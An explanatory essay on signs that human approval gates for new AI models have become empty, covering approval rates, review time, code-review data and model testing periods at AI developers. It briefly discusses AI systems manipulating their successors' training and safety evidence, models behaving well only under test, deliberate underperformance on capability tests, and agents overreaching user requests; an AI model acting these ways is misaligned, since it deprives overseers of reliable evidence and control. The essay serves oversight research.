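# Observable signs that human approval of AI successors has become empty

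## What an approval gate for a new AI model is, and what makes it empty

An approval gate is a point in the development of an AI model that the model may not pass until named people have signed off. Companies that build large AI models have several gates, such as before an expensive training run and before a public release. A company's current model now does much of the work of building its successor, the next model. It writes training code, runs experiments and helps produce the test results that people read before they approve.

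Many scientists regard human approval as the minimum safeguard on this process. Chinese and Western researchers at a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed that an AI system should be able to copy or improve itself only with "explicit human approval and assistance". But a company can keep the forms and signatures long after approval has stopped working as a safeguard, and from outside, the gate still looks much like a working one. Reviewers may have no time to look, may not understand what they are looking at, or may know that a refusal would change nothing.

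### How one model helps build the next

Building a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, takes engineering (writing code, running the machines) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results). Until about 2023, people did nearly all of both by hand. According to *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, this changed in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. By May 2026, it wrote over 80%. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

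The eightfold figure counts lines of code, a measure of quantity, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When the company polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks that is somewhat high too.

People still choose the goals. In one demonstration, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on the open safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale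 models.

The effect of this on human reviewers matters most for approval. Anthropic warns that if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review will become the bottleneck in AI development, and it reports in the same essay that code review is already a bottleneck inside the company. A company can relieve such a bottleneck by reviewing less or by giving the reviewing to AI as well. Anthropic has handed over some of its reviewing, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. This may well be an improvement, since the company found in a retrospective test that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

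In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite Anthropic's own measurements for August 2026, in which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. On Anthropic's scale, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". This definition includes human approval but, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, does not require the approver to understand the work.

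Until June 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents were running 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

None of this amounts to a model that builds its successor alone. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 said that AI had made research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast, as Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator that examined the company from August to October, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It attributed some 80% of the speedup to AI, according to Globaia's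 summary, and found that the AI was mainly assisting researchers. Given their considerable uncertainty, the two estimates seem compatible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast a better than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The gate also matters because reviewers could be relying on material from an AI system with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, considers AI systems that could "manipulate how their successor systems are trained and deployed" and manipulate the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

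### Where people can say no, and who they are

A successor passes at least four points at which people could stop it.

1. **Starting a large training run.** A refusal here is cheap, because the company has not yet spent the computing power. It also rests on the least evidence, since the model does not exist and reviewers can judge only the plan, the data and the predecessor. Flaws that slip through are expensive: Bodkin and colleagues note that removing one from a trained model means retraining, and that some may be undetectable by then.
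2. **Internal use.** Staff and their agents get a model before the public does. Several of the serious incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models, so a rule that applies only at public release would have missed them. Approval here can be conditional. In August 2026 OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and from then on allowed work with it only in higher-security research environments.
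3. **Use for research on further models.** Companies can easily fold this into internal use, but the stakes differ, because a flawed model that helps design its successor may pass the flaw on.
4. **Public release.** Reviewers have the most evidence at this stage and outsiders pay the most attention. By then the model may already have helped to build the next one.

Establishing who signs off on a new model is harder than one might expect. At Anthropic, the 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* had the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on a model's dangerous capabilities. A rewrite in February 2026 introduced Risk Reports, in which the company sets out its reasoning on whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board,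 may request an outside review of those reports and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). Neither power amounts to approving a model.

OpenAI's September 2026 account says that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" but doesn't specify their positions. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees both. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the response plan for a model that reaches a danger threshold goes to corporate governance bodies, such as the company's internal safety councils. In each case, the decision-makers belong to the company that wants the model, though Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors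 with access like an employee's.

Vagueness about approvers is common well beyond these companies. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability in language model applications, in fields such as medicine and banking, and found that researchers tend to invoke human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

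### A definition in two parts

Evidence and authority are a good place to start, because a gate can fail for want of either. Call a candidate *flawed* if it has a flaw serious enough to justify rejection, and *sound* otherwise. A working gate must do two things. First, it must discriminate:

P(approve | sound) > P(approve | flawed)

In words, a sound successor must have a better chance of approval than a flawed one. Second, the gate must have effect:

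P(goes ahead | approved) > P(goes ahead | refused)

where "goes ahead" means that the successor passes the point on schedule and without changes. A gate that fails either condition is empty.

| | A refusal changes what happens | A refusal changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound candidates are likelier to get approval** | Working gate, which may still err | Empty: reviewers spot the flaws and the flawed model goes ahead anyway |
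| **Sound and flawed candidates are equally likely to get approval** | Empty: refusals fall on good and bad models alike | Empty: the signature is a formality |

A little algebra shows why strength in one part cannot make up for absence of the other. Let D be the difference between the two probabilities in the first condition, and E the difference in the second. If what happens after the decision depends only on the decision, then

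P(goes ahead | sound) − P(goes ahead | flawed) = D × E

The left-hand side measures how much better a sound model fares than a flawed one, and the gate exists to create that difference. If D or E is zero, the product is zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers approve 95% of sound candidates and 60% of flawed ones, that approved models always go ahead, and that a refusal stops a model 80% of the time. Then D is 0.35, E is 0.8 and their product is 0.28. Overall, 96% of sound models and 68% of flawed ones go ahead. This gate is bad but not empty, because its approvals still carry some information. If one candidate in ten is flawed, approval lowers the chance that a given model is flawed from 10% to about 6.6%.

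A gate that approves 95% of sound candidates and 95% of flawed ones refuses one model in twenty, so it has refusals to show an auditor. But if 10% of candidates are flawed, a model it approves still has a 10% chance of being flawed. A single refusal, or a single bad model that got through, is therefore weak evidence of whether a gate works or is empty.

The definition needs a few qualifications to be usable:

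- D depends on the kind of flaw. Reviewers might reliably stop a model that crashes and have no ability at all to stop one that behaves well only under test.
- Automated checks may do all the discriminating. If software screens out the flawed candidates and people then sign whatever is left, the gate as a whole works while the human approval adds nothing. To judge the humans, an auditor has to look at D among the candidates that have already passed the automated checks.
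- D can be negative. If a flawed model is better than a sound one at producing reassuring evidence about its successor, reviewers who trust that evidence could end up favouring flawed successors. That is worse than an empty gate.

E needs similar caution about what counts as a change. After OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2% in a week, but other models made up about 85% of that drop. The restriction clearly affected Astra but barely changed the total amount of such work. For an approval gate, the relevant change is the one to the candidate under review.

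A company can also settle part of E in advance by writing down what a refusal will trigger. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the current version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It can still pause whenever it sees fit, so the effect of an objection depends more on the people in charge at the time and less on the policy's text.

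The two conditions above don't require understanding, but other accounts do. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, which is otherwise close to the two conditions. A reviewer who understands little of how a model was built could still discriminate by reading the results of good tests, and even full understanding has no effect if nobody listens to the reviewer. But relying on test results works only while the tests are trustworthy. Once the current model helps write and run them, a reviewer without independent understanding is unlikely to notice that something is wrong. So comprehension is probably best treated as a cause of discrimination, and it matters more as AI does more of the work.

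### Five signs

An auditor cannot measure D directly, because nobody knows at the time of the decision which successors are flawed, and a developer builds only a few major models a year, far too few for reliable statistics. E is easier to observe, but only when somebody refuses. However, an auditor can observe how the review is conducted, and five signs in it suggest that a gate has become empty.

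1. **Approval rates near one hundred percent** bear on discrimination, since a gate that approves everything approves sound and flawed candidates equally often.
2. **Shrinking review time** bears on discrimination too, because reviewers cannot act on a difference they had no time to find.
3. **No recorded dissent** bears mainly on discrimination, as people who examine hard cases independently should sometimes disagree, but silence can also mean that reviewers have learned that objecting has no effect.
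4. **Objections that never change the outcome** bear directly on effect.
5. **Reviewers who cannot predict how the successor will behave** bear on discrimination, because someone with no idea what a model will do is poorly placed to tell a sound one from a flawed one.

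## Approval rates near one hundred percent

The approval rate is the number of approvals divided by the number of candidates submitted for approval. Both numbers depend on choices that whoever counts them makes, and those choices can change the rate greatly. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) asks that every measure of oversight state its numerator, denominator, data source and period.

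### What goes into the fraction

OpenAI has published a clear example of the denominator problem, though it involves a much smaller kind of decision than approving an AI successor. Its coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox (a restricted environment) and needs approval for actions outside it. A second AI system, Auto-review, can give that approval in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and denied 7. The approval rate is 99.0% of reviewed actions, or 99.93% of all actions. The refusal rate differs by a factor of about 14 depending on which total is used, even though the reviewer's behavior is the same.

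The first difficulty in calculating an approval rate for successors is deciding what counts as one submission. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with added filters for requests on topics such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic reported some safety results for Mythos 5 "and by extension Fable 5", so an auditor could count one submission or two. The same question applies to cheaper variants, and if every variant counts, a developer can accumulate easy approvals. It is probably best to count one entry each time named people decide whether a particular candidate may pass a particular gate, and to keep separate totals for training, internal use, research use and release.

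The numerator, the number of approvals, is harder to count because many decisions fall between yes and no. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership makes the final decision and may release a model even though the group asked for more tests. The group and the leadership would then have different approval rates, and an auditor needs both. Anthropic published a full safety report on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without making the model generally available, according to *Overview*, a wiki about that report. This could count as a refusal of public release or an approval of limited use. A count of final decisions would also leave out delays, such as OpenAI's slowing of its next model in August 2026, which The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team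 that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer puts twelve candidates to a gate. Reviewers approve eight as submitted and two with restrictions. They send one back for retraining and approve it on the second attempt. The developer withdraws the last before any decision. Then the approval rate is:

- 100% of final decisions (11 of 11)
- 92% of candidates submitted (11 of 12)
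- 67% if only approval as submitted, at the first attempt, counts (8 of 12)

All three figures are accurate. The last is the most useful because it falls whenever the reviewers do anything other than sign. But a restriction should count against approval only if the reviewers asked for it. If the developer's plan already included the restriction, the reviewers approved the plan as submitted. If a company publishes the number of cases under each outcome, readers can compute whichever rate they want.

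### Twelve approvals in a row

Even a carefully defined approval rate is weak evidence when there have been few decisions. Suppose a gate works and would refuse 10% of candidates in the long run. If the decisions are independent, the probability of *n* approvals in a row is 0.9ⁿ. For twelve approvals this is 0.28, so a working gate would approve all twelve candidates more than a quarter of the time. The probability falls below 5%, the usual statistical threshold, only after 29 approvals in a row, which would take over seven years at four successors a year.

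| Share of candidates a working gate would refuse | Chance of twelve approvals in a row | Approvals in a row needed to fall below 5% | Years at four successors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 59 | 14.8 |
| 10% | 28% | 29 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 7% | 14 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 1% | 9 | 2.3 |

With zero refusals in twelve decisions, the highest true refusal rate *r* that the record does not exclude at the 5% level is about 0.22, found by solving (1 − *r*)¹² = 0.05. So a gate that has refused nothing in three years could still refuse more than a fifth of candidates in the long run.

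Twelve approvals out of twelve are still some evidence that a gate is empty. An empty gate, which approves everything, always produces this record, while a working gate that refuses 10% of candidates produces it 28% of the time. The record is therefore about 3.5 times as likely if the gate is empty, and an auditor who began at even odds should end up 78% confident that it is. But this depends heavily on the assumed 10%. If a working gate would refuse only 2% of candidates, the auditor should end up only 56% confident.

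The table also assumes that serious flaws occur independently. Successive models share data, code and staff, so their serious flaws probably come in clusters, which makes long runs of approvals more common at working gates than the table suggests. Waiting for more decisions doesn't help much, because over seven years the reviewers, criteria and models will all have changed. Pooling decisions from several companies gives larger numbers sooner, but it averages good gates with bad ones.

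### Innocent causes of a high rate

More decisions would settle what the approval rate is, but they would not settle why it is high. Let *q* be the base rate of flaws, the share of candidates that are flawed. Then

approval rate = (1 − *q*) × P(approve | sound) + *q* × P(approve | flawed)

A perfect gate approves every sound candidate and no flawed one, so its approval rate is 1 − *q*, or 98% if one candidate in fifty is flawed. A gate whose reviewers never open the file can also approve 98%. The approval rate alone can't distinguish the two, because it fixes only the combination of the three unknowns on the right side of the equation.

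An experiment on a different sort of approval shows how much the base rate matters. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated AI assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the required ones and 40.3% of the overreaching ones, or about 73% of all actions. If they behaved the same way with an assistant that overreached once in a hundred actions, they would approve about 94% of all actions. The difference between their two approval rates, called D in the definition of a working gate, is 0.54 in both cases. In practice they would probably become less watchful when overreach was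 rare, raising the overall rate further. Approval of the overreaching actions also varied widely, with 88% approving an unrequested call to the airport and only 21% approving a public post about the user's travels.

Screening before human review can raise the approval rate by removing flawed candidates. Suppose 10 of 40 candidates are flawed and automated tests remove 9 of those 10. Reviewers who judge perfectly will then approve 30 of the remaining 31, or 97%, although only 75% of the original candidates got through. Screening can also lower the approval rate by removing harmless cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets its coding agent read files and edit within a project without review, so that reviewing effort goes to riskier actions. The remaining cases are more likely to be flawed, so reviewers who are doing their job should approve a smaller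 share of them. To interpret an approval rate, an auditor therefore has to know which cases the screening removes.

Developers may also submit only what they expect to pass. A team that knows the reviewers will look for a certain flaw has good reason to fix it first, so even strict reviewers can end up approving every submission. Courts that grant nearly every application for a surveillance warrant are often defended this way. But the approval rate will also be near one hundred percent if developers know that the reviewers approve anything.

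The way to tell these cases apart is to log what happens before the formal decision:

- **Earlier drafts.** The developer records each version that a team proposed for the gate and then dropped or changed, with the reason. The auditor can then compute the rate from the first proposal, and see whether software, the team or a reviewer stopped each version.
- **Informal refusals.** A reviewer who tells a team in a meeting not to bring a model forward yet has made a decision. The log should give the date, the reviewer, the reason and what the team changed.
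- **Withdrawals.** If a developer withdraws a candidate after a reviewer's awkward question, the gate deserves some credit. If the company lost commercial interest in the model, it deserves none.

Correcting for a low base rate also requires outside information, such as independent tests on a sample of candidates or a count of serious flaws that emerge after approval.

Teams discard many versions of a model for ordinary engineering reasons, and a company could abuse such a log by relabelling these as safety refusals, making even a lax approval process look strict. Each entry should therefore date from the time of the refusal and name the approval criterion that the version failed. Few people keep such records even for simpler decisions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% said that they logged or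 audited what the agents did.

### Approvals by the thousand

Approval rates are available for coding agents, though not for model releases. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the figure at 97% by August. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the share of refusals more than halved in five months.

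Refusals would fall if the agent behaved better, but also if users got into the habit of approving. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time or as its tasks become more complex, which would point to acquiescence. Tracking disagreement by task complexity seems more useful, because improvement in the agent is a less likely explanation for fewer refusals on the hardest tasks than on simple ones.

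Anthropic accepts that most approval requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but it takes a 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively. It was explaining why an automated classifier would replace the requests by default, so it had a reason to make human review look bad. Its conclusion still looks right, because when it showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command mid-session, only 13.6% refused it.

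OpenAI's Auto-review makes an instructive comparison, as its approval rate is even higher. It approves 99.1% of real requests, and Trębacz and colleagues report that it denies 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent oversteps its instructions. If nearly all real requests are sound, the approval rate on them is close to P(approve | sound), and one can estimate D for both gates:

| | Approves of ordinary requests | Approves of dangerous test cases | Rough value of D |
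|---|---|---|---|
| People using Claude Code | 97% | 86.4% | 0.11 |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | 99.1% | 9.7% | 0.89 |

By this estimate, the gate that approves more is about eight times as good at telling dangerous actions from ordinary ones. The exact ratio is unreliable because the dangerous cases were different, and testers working on somebody else's project may take less care than users whose own files are at risk. But the gate that approves more is probably still the better one, because Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands that the testers saw, and an earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

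The 97% approval rate also excludes every action taken without a permission request. About 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests off. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users did so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. If the least patient users turn the requests off, the approval rate among those who keep them on understates how many actions go unreviewed.

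Surveys and interviews suggest that many approvals are habitual. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely to do this (61%) as the rest (67%), and the difference could easily be chance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because software practitioners in the study described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

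### From commands to models

These findings apply only partly to the approval of successors. The usual explanation for reflexive clicking is fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who reads five requests carefully but would rubber-stamp the three-hundredth. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both name this fatigue as a core weakness of approving actions one at a time. Someone who decides on four models a year has too few requests to tire in this way.

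Some evidence suggests that people treat larger decisions differently. The same Claude Code users who refuse 3% of permission requests reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted than a single command is, and presumably comes up less often. This is mildly encouraging for model releases. However, rejecting a plan takes a user only a few minutes, and they may do so simply because they prefer another approach. A company that refuses a model can lose months of work and a lot of revenue, and the reviewers work for that company. So reviewers could approve 97% of models for reasons that have little to do with fatigue.

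Approvals of agents' individual actions also affect the approval of a successor more directly. Reviewers of a successor rely on test results that AI agents helped to produce, and the developer's engineers decide what those agents may do. If the engineers approve 97% of requests without reading most of them, part of the evidence for release comes from work that no person checked. An auditor inside a developer could therefore ask for the approval rate on agents' actions in the teams that build and run the safety tests. Those teams handle enough requests for the auditor to measure changes in the rate from month to month.

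### What to compare the rate with

On its own, an approval rate near one hundred percent justifies little more than a closer look. A lower rate does not prove that review is meaningful either, since reviewers can refuse at random or over trivial matters. Ahn similarly argues that a high rate of human corrections to AI output does not prove good oversight, so auditors should also read individual cases. Setting reviewers a quota of refusals would be a mistake for the same reason, since they could meet it by rejecting sound models.

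The approval rate is much more informative when compared with an independent measure of how many candidates are flawed. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) recommends comparing a machine's measured error rate with how often reviewers overrule it. Ghanem writes that a reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing".

Approved models that later turn out to be flawed provide much stronger evidence than approvals alone. If reviewers have refused nothing and five of the models they approved proved seriously flawed, it is unlikely that their review process catches even half of all flawed candidates, because such a process would miss five in a row only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). That is stronger evidence than 29 approvals in a row with no known outcomes, which a process that refuses a tenth of its candidates would produce about 5% of the time. With three known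 misses instead of five, the figure is 12.5%, which is only suggestive. The auditor has to judge each flaw by the standard that applied when the reviewers signed, because a model that looks clearly dangerous after an incident may have passed every test available at the time.

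## Shrinking review time and attention

An approval rate doesn't reflect how much work went into each decision. An approval given after ten minutes with the test results affects the rate as much as one given after a week. Review time is worth measuring because it limits what reviewers could have found, and because AI can increase the amount of material to review much faster than a company can hire people to read it.

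### Hours spent and hours needed

News reports usually give the length of a review in days, which can overstate or understate the work done. A file may sit unopened for two weeks before someone reads it for an hour, while twelve people working in parallel can do more in a day than one person can in a week. The number of days also doesn't show how much there was to read.

A better measure is the *time-to-need ratio*:

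time-to-need ratio = hours reviewers actually spent / hours a competent reviewer would need for the material

Suppose the material on a successor runs to 400 pages and a competent reviewer reads 20 pages an hour. The review needs 20 hours, so if the reviewer recorded 5, the ratio of time spent to time needed is 0.25. If the next successor comes with 800 pages and the reviewer again spends 5 hours, the ratio halves to 0.125, but the recorded hours alone wouldn't show the drop. These sizes are realistic. The published safety report on Claude Mythos Preview has 244 pages, according to *Overview*, and would take about 12 hours to read at this pace, without any checking of the test logs behind it.

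A low ratio roughly limits how well a gate can tell sound candidates from flawed ones. Suppose that signs of a flaw appear on *k* pages scattered at random through the file, and that the reviewer reads a share *r* of the pages properly and skips the rest. The chance of reading at least one of those *k* pages is about 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ. At a ratio of 0.25, this is 25% for a flaw that shows on one page and 58% for a flaw that shows on three. At 0.125, the figures are 12.5% and 33%. If reviewers approve everything in which they find no flaw, then D, the difference between the approval rates of sound and flawed candidates, can't exceed this chance. Experienced reviewers should do better, because they go straight to the pages that matter, but they could do worse if they choose those pages from a summary that the current model wrote.

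A developer can manipulate the ratio. It can raise the ratio by giving reviewers a ten-page summary of the same 400 pages, or by running fewer tests so there is less to read. Padding lowers the ratio, since an AI-written report can be very long without containing more that a reviewer needs. So someone other than the developer should estimate the hours needed. An auditor could decide in advance which questions reviewers must be able to answer, then time a few qualified outsiders reviewing an older model.

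Adding up hours across reviewers can also overstate how much of the file was read. In the first example, four reviewers who spend 5 hours each total 20 hours, a ratio of 1. That figure is right if they divided the file between them, but if all four read the same first 100 pages, nobody read the other 300, and 0.25 is the better figure.

Outsiders usually know only the dates of a review, but these limit how many hours the reviewers could have spent. Five reviewers working eight hours a day for three days can't have spent more than 120 hours in total. If the material needed 400 hours, they gave it at most 30% of the time it needed. Dates can therefore prove that a review was inadequate, but not that it was adequate.

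Health insurance provides an extreme case. In 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. An algorithm had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna replied that it used the procedure for common, low-cost claims and that the procedure sped up payment to doctors. Cigna was in effect arguing that each claim needed very little time, but even if a claim needed only one minute, the ratio of time spent to time needed would be 0.02.

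### Code review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading AI company that publishes measures of whether its staff understand what AI agents produce, so they studied open-source projects, where anyone can see the code reviews. From the code-hosting site GitHub, they collected between 54,000 and 162,000 merged software changes per quarter from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents came into wide use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. To treat old and new changes alike, they counted only reviews and comments from the first eight weeks after submission.

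The study puts accounts that merged 300 or more changes in any one quarter in a separate group called fleet operators. It divides everyone else's changes by whether the code carried detectable traces of AI, such as a coding agent's signature.

| Source of the change | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | Reviewed by another person, June 2026 | Human comments per thousand lines, early 2024 | Human comments per thousand lines, June 2026 |
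|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no trace of AI | 78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Ordinary accounts, traces of AI | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.44 |
| Fleet operators | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.80 |

By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 level for changes without traces of AI. For changes with such traces, the figure was 36% of that same level.

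The share of changes that received any human review fell much less. AI-assisted changes were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get human review, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors instead of their number of changes. Much of the steep drop for fleet operators comes from projects that entered the data later. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of fleet operators' changes in June 2026. The monthly figures imply that people reviewed about 76% of all changes in those repositories in early 2024 and about 78% in June 2026.

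So people kept reviewing but commented less on each line. Among changes without traces of AI, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per change fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. These monthly figures suggest that longer changes account for roughly two-thirds of the decline in comments per line, and fewer comments per change for the rest. This resembles the reviewer who spends the same 5 hours on 800 pages, except that here the effort also shrank a little.

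The decline may have innocent explanations, such as cleaner code or automated reviewers dealing with the small problems first. The line counts also include machine-generated files, which nobody needs to comment on. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention" but don't specify how little attention is too little. They also warn that stable figures don't prove that people understand the code, which is partly why they propose examining staff directly. Several AI tools leave no trace, so the group without traces of AI certainly contains some AI-written code. This makes the comparison between the two groups less reliable than the decline over time.

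The study measures code review, which is very different from approving an AI successor. An open-source maintainer judges one small change and can often undo a mistake the next day. But the same pattern could plausibly occur at approval gates, since the formal step remained almost intact while reviewers paid less attention. An auditor who checked only whether a review had taken place would have noticed very little change.

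The decline may have gone further inside the leading companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous colleague, roon, thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Two remarks are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the growth in the amount of code. If Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and reviewers spend the same hours on it, review time per line falls to an eighth, not counting whatever time the company's automated reviewer saves.

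### Testing periods for new models

For whole models, most of the public evidence is elapsed time. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI, which used to allow months for safety testing, now gave testers days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* summarises the same report, adding that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Fitting six months of work into one week would have required about 26 times as many testers, or tools that did nearly all of it. The comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-4 may have been an unusually cautious case and nobody has published the hours behind either figure.

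Some of the testing also covered intermediate versions of OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that a former technical employee called this bad practice, while the company maintained that the versions were nearly identical to the final models. If they were not, some of the recorded hours were spent testing models that differed meaningfully from the final ones.

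Outside evaluators were also short of time. The evaluator METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software for letting the models act as agents, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Short tests therefore tend to underestimate dangerous abilities, since testers who stop early can miss an ability but are unlikely to find one that isn't there. METR's 2026 examination of Anthropic covered the company's work more broadly, so its length is not comparable with that of a test of a single model.

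Anthropic says that at an earlier gate, before it let staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, it carried out a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developers intend. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, discusses this review in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic had never before held such a review ahead of internal use, according to *Section 1* of a wiki on the model's safety report, so review time at this gate went up.

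The review also shows how elapsed time can understate effort. A team from several departments ran about twelve lightweight assessments in parallel, according to another wiki page, *claude mythos preview*. One assessment replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's staff to see how the new model would respond. Another checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities. If two people worked ten hours on each assessment, the company spent about 240 person-hours in one day. Nobody outside the company can estimate how many hours were needed, so outsiders can't judge whether that was enough.

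Staff got the model on February 24, 2026, six weeks before Anthropic published the full safety report, its *System Card* (2026), on April 7. During those weeks, the company used the model internally on the basis of the short review. According to IST, Anthropic notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, which makes the shortest review in the process particularly important.

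In the most recent cases, Anthropic has allowed more time. By the end of November 2026, it had pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model (a model among the most capable) and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It had also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company says the delay let it move staff to security work, and that they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. These fixes are better evidence than the length of the delay because they are a result of work. However, most of that work went into the company's internal systems, so it is weak evidence of how closely anyone examined a candidate model.

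### Why a 14-day wait is not a review

In the same announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the commitment, which Amodei calls an experiment and a "first small step". Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

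The wait affects only one of the four gates, the use of a model for research on further models. As worded, it lets staff use the new model for other work in the meantime and doesn't require anyone to examine the model. The wait ends after 14 days whatever anyone has found, and nobody has to sign anything, although Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the period over time. Ten reviewers could have 800 hours available in those two weeks, but the time-to-need ratio would still be zero if none of them opened the file.

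*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also treats waiting and reviewing as separate matters. It proposes five principles for legislation and lists risk assessments, testing and speed limits separately. According to the passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training or internally deploying a new frontier model. A company could keep to the waiting period but skip the assessment, or complete the assessment without waiting.

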